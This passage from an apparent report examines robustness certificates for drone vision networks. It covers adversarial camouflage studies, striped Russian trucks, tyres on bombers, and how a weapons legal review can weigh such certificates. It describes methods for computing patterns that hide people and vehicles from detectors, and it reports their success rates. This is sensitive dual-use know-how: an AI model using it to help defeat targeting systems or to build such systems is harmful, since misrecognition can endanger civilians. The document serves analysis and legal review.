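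Researchers usually test patches by pasting them into digital pictures. This is less of a problem for certificates than for other defences because the proof allows any pixel values inside the region, so it holds regardless of print quality, fading or sunlight on the patch. But the proof also assumes that everything outside the region stays the same. A panel can cast a shadow on the hull, and camera blur or resizing can spread the panel's edges by a few pixels, so the assumed region has to include a margin.

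Printed patches pose a greater risk to uncertified defences. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. PAD, one of the best defences on digital pictures, did worse than many others on these photographs because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. The attacks also weakened with distance. Without a certificate, only tests under realistic conditions can reveal such effects.

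### Foliage, netting and smoke

A patch certificate covers anything that could fill the stated region, whether or not someone designed it. This includes a bush in front of a tank, if the bush fits inside the region. The certificate needs no separate description of leaves, which avoids the main difficulty with learned weather sets.

This guarantee covers even the pattern that confuses the network most, so it is stronger than natural obstruction, such as a bush, requires. A verifier can often prove more by limiting what fills the region. If a 32-pixel square of one fixed grey hides part of the tank image, there are only 37,249 possible images, one for each position of the square, and running the network on all of them shows whether it always classifies the tank correctly. If the shade can vary, the possible images for each position form a straight line, as they do for haze.

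OccRob, a program that Guo and colleagues published in 2023, handles obstructing rectangles more generally. It encodes the obstruction as extra layers at the front of the network and passes the enlarged network to an existing verifier. Guo and colleagues also proved that verifying robustness to obstruction is NP-complete, as is verifying robustness within a norm ball.

Real foliage rarely forms a single block. If leaves hide 2% of the tank image, about 1,000 pixels, in a hundred small clumps spread over the vehicle, treating each clump as a patch would require 200 masks at a time. The clumps could instead be treated as one patch, but the mask would then have to be as large as the vehicle, leaving the network nothing to recognise.

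Voting does not solve this either. A defence could show the network many random samples of pixels instead of strips, and count the answers. A sample of 34 pixels has about a 50% chance of including at least one from a leaf. With larger samples, the leaves affect more than half the votes and could overturn even a unanimous result. So a certificate of this kind would need a network that can recognise a tank from 34 of the picture's 50,176 pixels. The simulated snow that van Woerden and colleagues used, with dots one to three pixels wide, causes the same difficulty.

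Smoke usually thins out gradually, so there may be no boundary beyond which the picture is unchanged, and a region large enough to contain all the smoke may include most of the picture. A verifier could use the haze formula with a different density at each pixel, but it would then need realistic limits on how the density varies.

A camouflage net or painted pattern covers the whole vehicle, so any mask that removes it also hides the whole vehicle.

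## Paint and camouflage over the whole target

Armies have long used green and brown paint, or nets, to make vehicles resemble the ground behind them. At its best, this camouflage turns an obvious target into the faint one described earlier. Disruptive patterns instead use bold, contrasting shapes that leave an object easy to notice but make its outline, size or direction of travel hard to judge. The best-known example is dazzle paint, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 so that German submarine crews would misjudge the course and speed of ships.

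Adversarial camouflage is a pattern computed to make a network err. It can look like ordinary woodland camouflage, so you can't always identify it by appearance. The best evidence that a pattern is adversarial is that a random arrangement of the same colours has little effect on the network. The errors must then come from the computed arrangement.

### How a computed pattern is chosen

A crew painting a target has to choose one pattern that keeps working as the drone circles, the sun moves and the distance changes, whereas an attacker with access to the drone's memory could compute a new change for every image.

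Researchers therefore build a 3D model of the object and render it with a trial pattern from many viewpoints and in many kinds of light. They run a detector on the pictures, and a computer adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's average confidence. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, describe the goal for a vehicle roughly as follows:

choose the pattern T that minimises the average of L(T, c) over the conditions c.

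Here c combines the camera angle, distance and lighting, and L is small when the detector misses the vehicle.

A camouflage pattern can work well on average but fail in some conditions, so Lou and colleagues give more weight to pictures in which the detector still finds the car. In simulation, this lowered the average precision of six detectors from 9.7% to 6.8%. A crew can still benefit from a pattern that fails occasionally, but a certificate against paint must hold for every permitted pattern in every condition it covers.

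### Results in simulation

Three other studies from 2026 attack person detectors. *AdvTiles*, by Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, builds a pattern for a shirt and trousers out of small camouflage-like tiles. *VFACamou*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), designs clothing that is meant to hide people from drones and keeps its colours close to jungle green, desert yellow or urban grey.

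*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses angular patches that resemble splinter camouflage. The method fixes the colours in advance and computes only where the patches go. Its palettes, such as Sahara and Forest Spring, come from Camogen, a camouflage generator.

The table shows each pattern's simulated effect on the detector that the researchers computed it against.

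| Study | Target | Detector | Comparison | With the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Person | YOLOv5 | Random camouflage: 12.8% missed | 97.5% missed |
| Yan and colleagues | Person | Faster R-CNN | None with random camouflage | 93.0% missed |
| Lou and colleagues | Car | YOLOv3 | Original car: average precision 52.5% | 2.3% |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Person | YOLOv10 | Random pattern: average precision 70% | 26% |

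The last row shows the largest drop among five palettes, but each of the other four also lowered the detector's performance by at least 32 points. The comparisons with random patterns are the most informative, because they show that an unfamiliar pattern does little on its own and that most of the effect comes from the arrangement the computer found.

Covering the whole surface also makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues tested several older patches both singly and repeated across all the clothing. A 2019 design hid people in 12.6% of pictures as a single patch, no better than random camouflage, but in 62.1% when repeated. AdvReal, a newer design, rose from 72.5% to 97.2%, almost the same as AdvTiles. The main advantage of AdvTiles over AdvReal may therefore be its more natural look.

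Attacks on vehicles have improved quickly. Lou and colleagues tested successive methods on 4,320 simulated pictures of a car, in six kinds of weather and light, at distances of 5 to 20 metres and from camera angles between level and straight down. Six detectors had an average precision of 61.3% on the original car. This fell to 47.6% with a method from 2022, to 13.3% with the best method from 2025, and to 6.8% with the team's own method.

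An attacker may not know which network a drone uses, so it matters whether a pattern also works on other networks. Success on other networks varies widely. The pattern Yan and colleagues computed against Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv3 in 40.3% of cases and from two other detectors in 95.6%. A second version, computed against YOLOv8, succeeded in 66.9% of cases on that detector but in 13.6% on YOLOv9.

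Lou and colleagues' car pattern worked less well on DINO and GLIP, two larger, more general vision foundation models. DINO's average precision fell from 89.9% to 74.2% and GLIP's from 93.9% to 67.5%, so both still found the car in most pictures. But the team had computed the pattern against YOLOv3, and one computed against DINO itself might do much more damage.

### Printed clothes and a model car

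Wang and colleagues printed their pattern on clothing and filmed people wearing it indoors and outdoors. The clothing hid the wearer in more than 90% of cases at most viewing angles around a full circle, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that a computed pattern can still work when printed on cloth that folds. The evidence would be stronger if the main text reported how many people and pictures the test used.

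The effect of distance is clearer from the simulations. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector missed the person.

| Clothing | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |

The pattern's advantage over random camouflage shrank from 79 points at 3 metres to 29 points at 9 metres, probably because its details blur together as the person gets smaller in the picture. A drone works from much farther away, although a zoom lens can make a distant person look just as large. Success also fell at steeper angles, from 98.8% with the camera 5 degrees above the horizontal to 88.9% at 30 degrees, the steepest angle tested.

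Yan and colleagues printed their pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone. They report that the pattern remained effective against five detectors as the pose, angle and distance changed, but they show the success rates only in a chart. They computed the pattern for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, which leaves out a drone directly overhead.

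They also count an attack's success frame by frame, but a drone has many frames in which to find someone. If a detector misses a person in 93% of frames and each frame is an independent trial, it has an 89% chance of finding the person at least once in 30 frames, about a second of video. The real chance is lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but a high success rate per frame still doesn't mean that the drone will lose its target.

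Lou and colleagues ran the vehicle test on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They put printed stickers on the model and photographed it from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car. They took about 1,200 pictures of each pattern and ran YOLOv3 on them. The table shows the detector's average precision in three kinds of light and includes results for GCAC, a 2025 method.

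| Model car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| GCAC pattern | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% |
| R-PGA pattern | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% |

In normal light the two patterns performed similarly, but in low light the older one lost most of its effect. A test on one bright afternoon could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate a pattern's effect. The model car also had no mud, dents or missing paint, and it was never driven.

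The Fraunhofer researchers did not print their patterns and say explicitly that they do not claim physical stealth. Their simulations suggest why printing could be difficult. When they kept a pattern's arrangement but swapped its palette for another, the detector performed about as well as it did on random patterns. Changing a single colour had a smaller effect, up to 17 points. Faded paint or poorly matched pigment might therefore spoil such a pattern, unless its designer had allowed for those changes.

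### Do the attacked detectors resemble fielded ones?

The attacked detectors are general-purpose networks. Lou and colleagues and the Fraunhofer researchers used versions trained on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. None of the four studies reports testing a detector trained to find military vehicles or one known to be used in a weapon.

Fielded detectors may somewhat resemble those in published tests, because detectors in the YOLO family are fast and small enough for a drone and armed forces can retrain them on their own pictures. But retraining changes the weights, and results on other networks show that a pattern's success can depend heavily on the weights. Liezenga and colleagues found that detectors without military training did badly on military footage, so a fielded network has probably had such training. An opponent who captured a drone might recover its network and compute a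 pattern against it directly, but a reviewer relying on published results would still be uncertain whether those results apply to the fielded network.

The sensors may differ as well. All four studies used ordinary colour pictures, whereas Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

Aircraft attracted early research because they are hard to hide under nets. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari and colleagues proposed laying computed patches on top of large military assets such as aeroplanes. They found that a patch covering a small part of an object could hide the whole object from a detector.

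The best-known case in the field used tyres, a cruder method. A satellite picture from August 28, 2023 shows them on the wings and fuselage of a Russian Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, recalls that his publication, The War Zone, suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare sensor images with stored ones.

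In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI models and data. She said that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose.

Moore was well placed to know how such models behave, so her remark is reasonable evidence that tyres can disrupt some of them. It does not show that the tyres protected any bomber. She gave no failure rate and named no model, and the seeker on a Ukrainian missile may work differently from the models she had in mind. There is also no sign that anyone used a computer to choose where the tyres went.

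### Striped trucks and AI-guided drones

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. Newdick describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one like zebra stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that the pictures appeared as Ukraine was expanding its medium-range drone strikes on supply routes.

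The pictures show the paint, but its purpose is inferred. The inference is plausible, and Russian bloggers and Western experts share it. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, quotes a blogger who says the paint is meant to counter the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses AI-assisted targeting in the last phase of its flight. Whether the paint works is unknown. One Russian blogger in the report thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms, and Newdick writes that its effectiveness remains to be seen.

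To explain how the paint could work, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* that it pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images the classifier was trained on. Unlike adversarial camouflage, this requires no computer or knowledge of the network. The simulations with random patterns suggest some caution, because detectors still found most people in clothing that was new to the detectors. But white stripes over a whole truck are a far bolder change than random camouflage on a shirt, so those results don't settle whether the paint works.

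The stripes also make a truck easier for people to see, and many AI-assisted drones still have a human operator involved in critical decisions. Newdick therefore expects the paint to be most useful while a drone is searching on its own. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that the stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute added that much depends on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature.

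Chapple (2026) reports in *Zebra Trucks* that experts expect any one vivid pattern to work only briefly. Humphreys says that the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and the retraining would have to start again. Newdick points out that a retrained drone might even search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that training too aggressively on one pattern could make the system flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

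How long each round lasts depends on which side can adapt faster. Painting a truck takes little time or money. Collecting thousands of pictures of a new pattern may be hard, although developers can also create training pictures digitally. Moore made a related point about the tyres, that programmers could spend a great deal of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appeared. This argument applies mainly to patterns that stand out. If a computed pattern looks like ordinary camouflage, the opponent may take longer to notice the need to retrain.

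### Why a patch certificate cannot cover the whole target

A certificate could in principle end this cycle by covering new patterns before anyone paints them. Patch certificates come closest because they hold for any content inside a region. But when paint covers the whole vehicle, a PatchCleanser mask that hides all the paint also hides the vehicle.

In the earlier example, the tank spans 150 of the picture's 224 pixels. Removing a square patch of that width with a 6 by 6 grid of masks requires each mask to be 162 pixels wide, which blacks out 52% of the picture. When a mask covers the tank, only sand, perhaps some track marks and a few trees are left. If the network still output "tank" from this context, it would also output "tank" for an ambulance in the same place.

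If a certificate for the tank image allows any pixel values in the region the tank fills, it covers images that show an ambulance or bare sand there. The certificate is sound only if the network classifies all of these images as "tank". This requirement comes from the perturbation set, so no defence can avoid it, whether it uses masking, voting, linear relaxation or a method not yet invented.

Giving the verifier the tank's exact outline does not solve the problem either. If the pixels inside the outline can take any values, they can match the sand and make the outline disappear. Real paint cannot remove the tank's shadow, flatten the turret or match the background from every direction at once. A useful certificate would have to restrict the pixel changes to those that paint can produce.

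### What a certificate over paint would need

Such a certificate would start with bounds on the colour of each part of the surface, carry them through the rendering process to obtain bounds on the pixels, and then carry those through the network. The claim to be proved would be:

for every paint a in the permitted set and every camera position c in the stated range, F(picture of the tank with paint a from position c) = "tank".

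With a fixed camera, fixed lighting and matt paint, the rendering step is simple. To a good approximation,

pixel value = light × reflectance,

where reflectance is the share of the light that the paint sends back. The value depends linearly on the reflectance, so a verifier can treat the formula in the same way as the one for haze. Glossy paint would need a more complicated formula, because its highlights move with the camera.

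The permitted set is difficult to choose. Suppose the light on the hull is 0.8 and the paint can have any reflectance from 0.05 (nearly black) to 0.85 (nearly white). Each hull pixel can then take any value from 0.04 to 0.68. Over the vehicle's pixels, this is an L-infinity ball of radius 0.32, or about 82/255, ten times the largest radius in the earlier table of certified accuracies. The set also includes a hull with a value of 0.68 in front of sand with a value of 0.7. This is the same faint vehicle as before, five brightness steps from the ground, and the network would have to recognise it from little more than its shadow.

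Smaller sets are more promising. An even layer of dust on a known paint scheme is probably the easiest case. The haze formula applies to the vehicle alone, with the colour of the dust replacing the brightness of the haze, so existing verifiers could handle it. A supplier could also certify a list of standard paint schemes one by one. Neither certificate would cover a new pattern that an opponent designed later.

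Covering a whole family of patterns is much harder. The Fraunhofer patterns have 256 movable points and therefore 512 coordinates, about as many numbers as each code in Wong and Kolter's learned weather sets. A small movement of one point can also switch a pixel from one colour to another, which makes linear bounds loose. Checking every pattern individually is infeasible, because even a grid of 100 squares, each filled with any of 76 tiles, allows more than 10^188 patterns.

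The camera moves too, so the proof has to cover a range of colours combined with a range of camera positions. Abstract rendering is the obvious starting point because it already computes bounds on pixels from a 3D model, and each blob's colour in that model could be given as a range instead of a fixed number. A range of colours would loosen the bounds, possibly by a lot, and the earlier proof for a truck left many viewing directions undecided even with fixed colours.

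It is unclear whether anyone has built a certificate that covers changes to the paint of a whole vehicle. The abstract-rendering proofs for the truck, car and aeroplane varied only the camera's position. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* recommends adversarial training and tailored training images as defences, which may help but do not prove robustness.

It might be easier to prove the weaker claim that, for every permitted paint, the network recognises the tank in at least one of several views. A crew can't repaint a tank while a drone flies around it, so the same paint has to work in every view. Paint that matches the sand from above may stand out against a line of trees from the side, and a proof could use this. The verifier would have to analyse all the views together, with the same unknown paint in each, and the system would have to act on a single recognition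 even when it missed the tank in the other views. This would also cause more false alarms, since mistaking an ambulance for a tank in one view would be enough to trigger one.

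## What a legal review of a weapon can take from these certificates

A false alarm of this kind could kill the people in the ambulance, so both lawyers and engineers have to judge the network. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies from the first studies of a weapon until its adoption. According to *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017), Article 36 codified an existing customary duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith.

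*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), starts from the principle that armed forces do not have an unlimited choice of weapons. The ICRC reads Article 36 as requiring states to set up an internal review procedure, but the article does not prescribe a method. Each state therefore decides what weight to give a robustness certificate.

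### Why recognition errors matter in law

Article 48 of the protocol requires forces to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be one. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. An ICRC leaflet on weapon reviews highlights this rule.

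A weapon whose network regularly mistakes ambulances for tanks could lead its users to break any of these rules. But none of the rules sets a permitted error rate, so a reviewer has no legal threshold to compare with a figure such as 65%.

A correct label also does not make an attack lawful. Under Article 52, the way people use an object can turn it into a military objective, so a civilian truck may be a lawful target while it carries shells. Attacking a tank crew that is trying to surrender is unlawful. A certificate that the network always outputs "tank" does not show how a vehicle is being used or whether its crew is trying to surrender.

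In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC also called on states to adopt new rules banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two more years developing rules, but Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and the talks ended without a mandate for a treaty. For now, reviewers have to work with existing law.

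### Camouflage and decoys are lawful

Article 37(2) of the protocol lists camouflage and decoys as examples of lawful ruses of war, so a crew may paint its tank with zebra stripes. The article does not mention patterns computed to fool a network, but these are most naturally a form of camouflage. The limit is perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection, for example by attacking from a tank disguised as an ambulance.

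Goussac and Liivoja wrote that a reviewer must foresee a weapon's effects in normal or expected use. Since the enemy may lawfully use paint and decoys, and Russia already uses both in Ukraine, a reviewer should count them as normal conditions. If a supplier has tested a network only on clear photographs of undisguised vehicles, the results leave out much of its expected use.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

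The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It also requires realistic testing that gives sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and it lists decoys among the causes of failure. By this standard, paint and inflatable tanks deserve more attention than an attacker who sets individual pixel values in the drone's memory.

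Certificates fit better with the directive's narrower requirement that testers verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If a design requirement states that the label must stay the same when the picture rotates by up to 10 degrees, a proof is the most direct evidence available. But a supplier who writes both the requirement and the proof can choose a range the network already passes, so a reviewer should compare that range with flight recordings that show how far the camera rolls.

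The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the system with new data. This is sensible when the enemy keeps changing its camouflage paint, but a certificate doesn't carry over to the retrained network, so each retraining requires a new one. Fast verifiers shorten that work. Super-DeepG, at its best speed of 1.9 seconds per image, would recheck 10,000 small photographs in about five hours. Its predecessor needed 2,390 seconds per image and would take about nine months.

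Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, separately from the legal review. They need new approval if the expected countermeasures or other factors change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A new enemy camouflage could therefore require a new approval as well as a new certificate.

The directive is under revision. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could weaken testing. In a letter to the defense secretary, he asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing and verification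 or limited human judgement over the use of force.

The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", so "certified robust" in a supplier's file means much less than "robust" in the memorandum. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which is closer to what a certificate can support, provided the supplier states the conditions.

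### One certificate in a review file

Suppose a supplier states that 65% of test images are certified for rotations within 10 degrees. Super-DeepG reached this figure on everyday photographs, with a clean accuracy of 74%. The table gives an invented breakdown of 1,000 test images for a network that has the same two figures but sorts vehicles into tanks, civilian trucks and ambulances.

| Object in the image | Images | Correct label | Correct label, certified | Label "tank" | Certified never "tank" |
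|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 700 | 600 | 560 | 600 | not applicable |
| Civilian truck | 200 | 110 | 80 | 40 | 130 |
| Ambulance | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 650 | 660 | 190 of 300 |

The overall figure of 65% comes mostly from the pictures of tanks. The verifier certified 80% of those but only 10% of the pictures of ambulances, which matter most to a lawyer worried about unlawful attacks. A supplier could raise the figure just by adding more pictures of tanks.

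Ordinary certified accuracy is also stricter than the law requires for ambulances. If the network mistakes an ambulance for a civilian truck, a weapon that attacks only tanks still holds its fire. The more relevant claim for a picture x of a civilian vehicle is

for every angle θ from −10° to 10°, F(x rotated by θ) ≠ "tank".

To prove this, a verifier only has to show that "tank" never has the highest score. Either "ambulance" or "civilian truck" can score higher than the other as the picture turns. In the invented test, the verifier proves this weaker claim for 60 ambulances but certifies the exact label for only 10.

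The supplier's sentence supports some statements in the review file but not others.

| Statement in the file | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The network labels 65% of the test images correctly at every angle in the range | Yes | This is certified accuracy, if the supplier counted only correct labels and proved the whole range |
| At least about 60% of similar images would remain correct under any such rotation | Yes, with 99% confidence | Hoeffding's inequality allows for sampling error if the 1,000 images are a random sample |
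| The network fails on the other 35% | No | It labels 26% incorrectly before any rotation, and the remaining 9% are correct but uncertified |
| The network copes with a tilting drone | No | The proof covers rotation in the picture plane, but not pitch, yaw or parallax |
| The network rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks | No | The overall figure does not separate the classes or the kinds of error |
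| The network copes with camouflage and decoys | No | Neither is in the perturbation set |
| The weapon can distinguish military objectives from civilian objects | No | This also depends on the other sensors, the operators and how people use the objects |

The share of "tank" labels that are wrong also depends on the mix of vehicles in the field. In the test, the network outputs "tank" 660 times, and 60 of those labels (9%) are wrong. Suppose the weapon is then deployed at a road used by 50 tanks and 950 civilian vehicles. If the error rates stay the same, it will label about 43 tanks correctly and mislabel 190 civilian vehicles as tanks. More than four fifths of its "tank" labels will be wrong, although the network and its certificate have not changed.

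### Countermeasures that divert a weapon onto civilians

An enemy's countermeasure can also put civilians at risk. Suppose a drone is searching a road for a tank, and a patch on the tank causes the network to classify it as a truck. The drone flies on and strikes a bus that the network misclassifies as a tank. The side that launched the drone would normally have the attacker's legal duties, but the patch contributed to the harm.

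In *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik asks when responsibility in such cases should pass from the user of an AI system to the party behind the countermeasure, and proposes a model based on foreseeable harm. Under that model, a crew that hides its tank with no reason to expect civilian harm is in a different position from one that knows its pattern will send the weapon towards a bus. The case is clearer still if someone puts a pattern on the bus itself to attract fire.

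The side using the weapon still has its own duties. Under Article 51(8) of the protocol, a party must take precautions even when its enemy violates the rules protecting civilians. A reviewer should therefore ask how the weapon behaves when countermeasures are present, even if the enemy might share the blame.

ObjectSeeker's proof covers patches that hide an object, so it applies to the patch on the tank but not to a pattern that makes the network mistake a bus for a tank. For the bus, a reviewer could ask for a patch certificate that the network will never label a picture of a bus "tank", whatever the patch shows. If the network mistakes a bus with no patch for a tank, that is an ordinary recognition error, and the supplier needs to test the network on many unaltered pictures of civilian vehicles.

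### Minimum evidence or misplaced confidence

Verification is most useful to a legal review when it fails and produces a counterexample, because the reviewer can inspect the image. Verifiers can often find such images, as α,β-CROWN did for most of the road-sign problems in the VNN-COMP contest. A reviewer who received such results for a weapon could send the network back before anyone paid for a trial with real vehicles.

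This supports the view of Mangal and colleagues that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. A network that changes its answer when a picture rotates by 2 degrees probably isn't ready for a moving drone. A verifier running out of time is not evidence that the network is unready.

The opposing concern is that officials will treat a successful proof as evidence about the whole weapon. Cullen and colleagues have the same concern about security systems in general. A ministry under pressure to field a weapon quickly might use a certificate to justify fewer trials. This would be a mistake even if the proof were flawless, because the trials are meant to test the weapon against snow, paint and decoys, which the proof doesn't cover.

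A ministry could also do harm by setting a high certification threshold. Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy, so a supplier who has to meet the threshold might deliver a network that makes many more mistakes on ordinary images. In a weapon, some of these mistakes could be attacks on civilians.

Certificates seem worth requesting as an early filter. Counterexamples can justify rejecting or retraining a network, but successful proofs should not shorten the field trials.

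Certificates could also be useful once a weapon is in service. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for changes in the environment and in the data that a weapon receives. A technician could run the verifier on recorded pictures and measure the share that receive a certificate for the label the network gave, without knowing the correct labels. If that share were 70% on the test images and 40% in the field, the pictures would probably have changed in some way. A steady share would be less informative, because a network can be consistently wrong about a new decoy.

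### What a usable certificate must state

The supplier should first give the perturbation set in units that a reviewer can compare with field conditions. "Within 10 degrees" could mean 10 degrees in each direction or 10 degrees in total, and it could refer to the picture or to the camera. The supplier should specify which, and whether the range allows any other change, such as brightness or pixel noise. The supplier also has to name the exact version of the network and state whether the proof covers a single run or a vote over results from masked or noisy copies of the picture.

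The description of the test images should give the number in each class, the size of the targets, the place, time and camera used, and how the supplier chose the images. A thousand neighbouring frames from one video are much weaker evidence than images of a thousand separate vehicles. Small classes need particular care. In the invented test, the verifier proves that the network never answers "tank" for 60 of 100 ambulances, but with 99% confidence Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for only about 45% of similar ambulances.

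For each class, the supplier should report clean accuracy and the share of inputs certified. It should also report the number of stable errors, such as ambulances labelled "tank" at every angle in the range, because a check during flight would not catch them. For probabilistic methods, the supplier should add the chance of a false certificate.

The statement also has to explain what the weapon does when certification fails. If the supplier certifies images only before delivery, the file should make clear that a failed proof changes nothing in flight. If the weapon checks each new image, it could hold fire or ask an operator when a check fails. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. However, the operator may be out of radio contact, and an enemy could make the check fail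 on purpose.

Checking in flight also takes time. At 30 metres per second, a drone travels 57 metres in the 1.9 seconds that Super-DeepG needs to check one small photograph. The directive does not define safety as never engaging a target, so a supplier should report both how often the check would prevent lawful attacks and how often it would prevent unlawful ones.

For the invented network, a usable entry in the review file might read as follows:

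> Network version 4.2 labelled 740 of 1,000 test images correctly. For 650 of these, the verifier proved that the label stays correct at every rotation of the picture from −10 to 10 degrees, with no other change. The 650 are 560 of the 700 tank images, 80 of the 200 civilian truck images and 10 of the 100 ambulance images. Of the 300 images of civilian vehicles, the verifier proved that, within this range of rotations, the network never answers "tank" for 190 and always answers "tank" for 25. It proved neither for the other 85. The proofs do not cover changes of viewpoint, weather, paint, patches or decoys. The weapon does not repeat the verification in flight. An operator must confirm every target, and the weapon breaks off the attack if it loses contact with the operator before confirmation.
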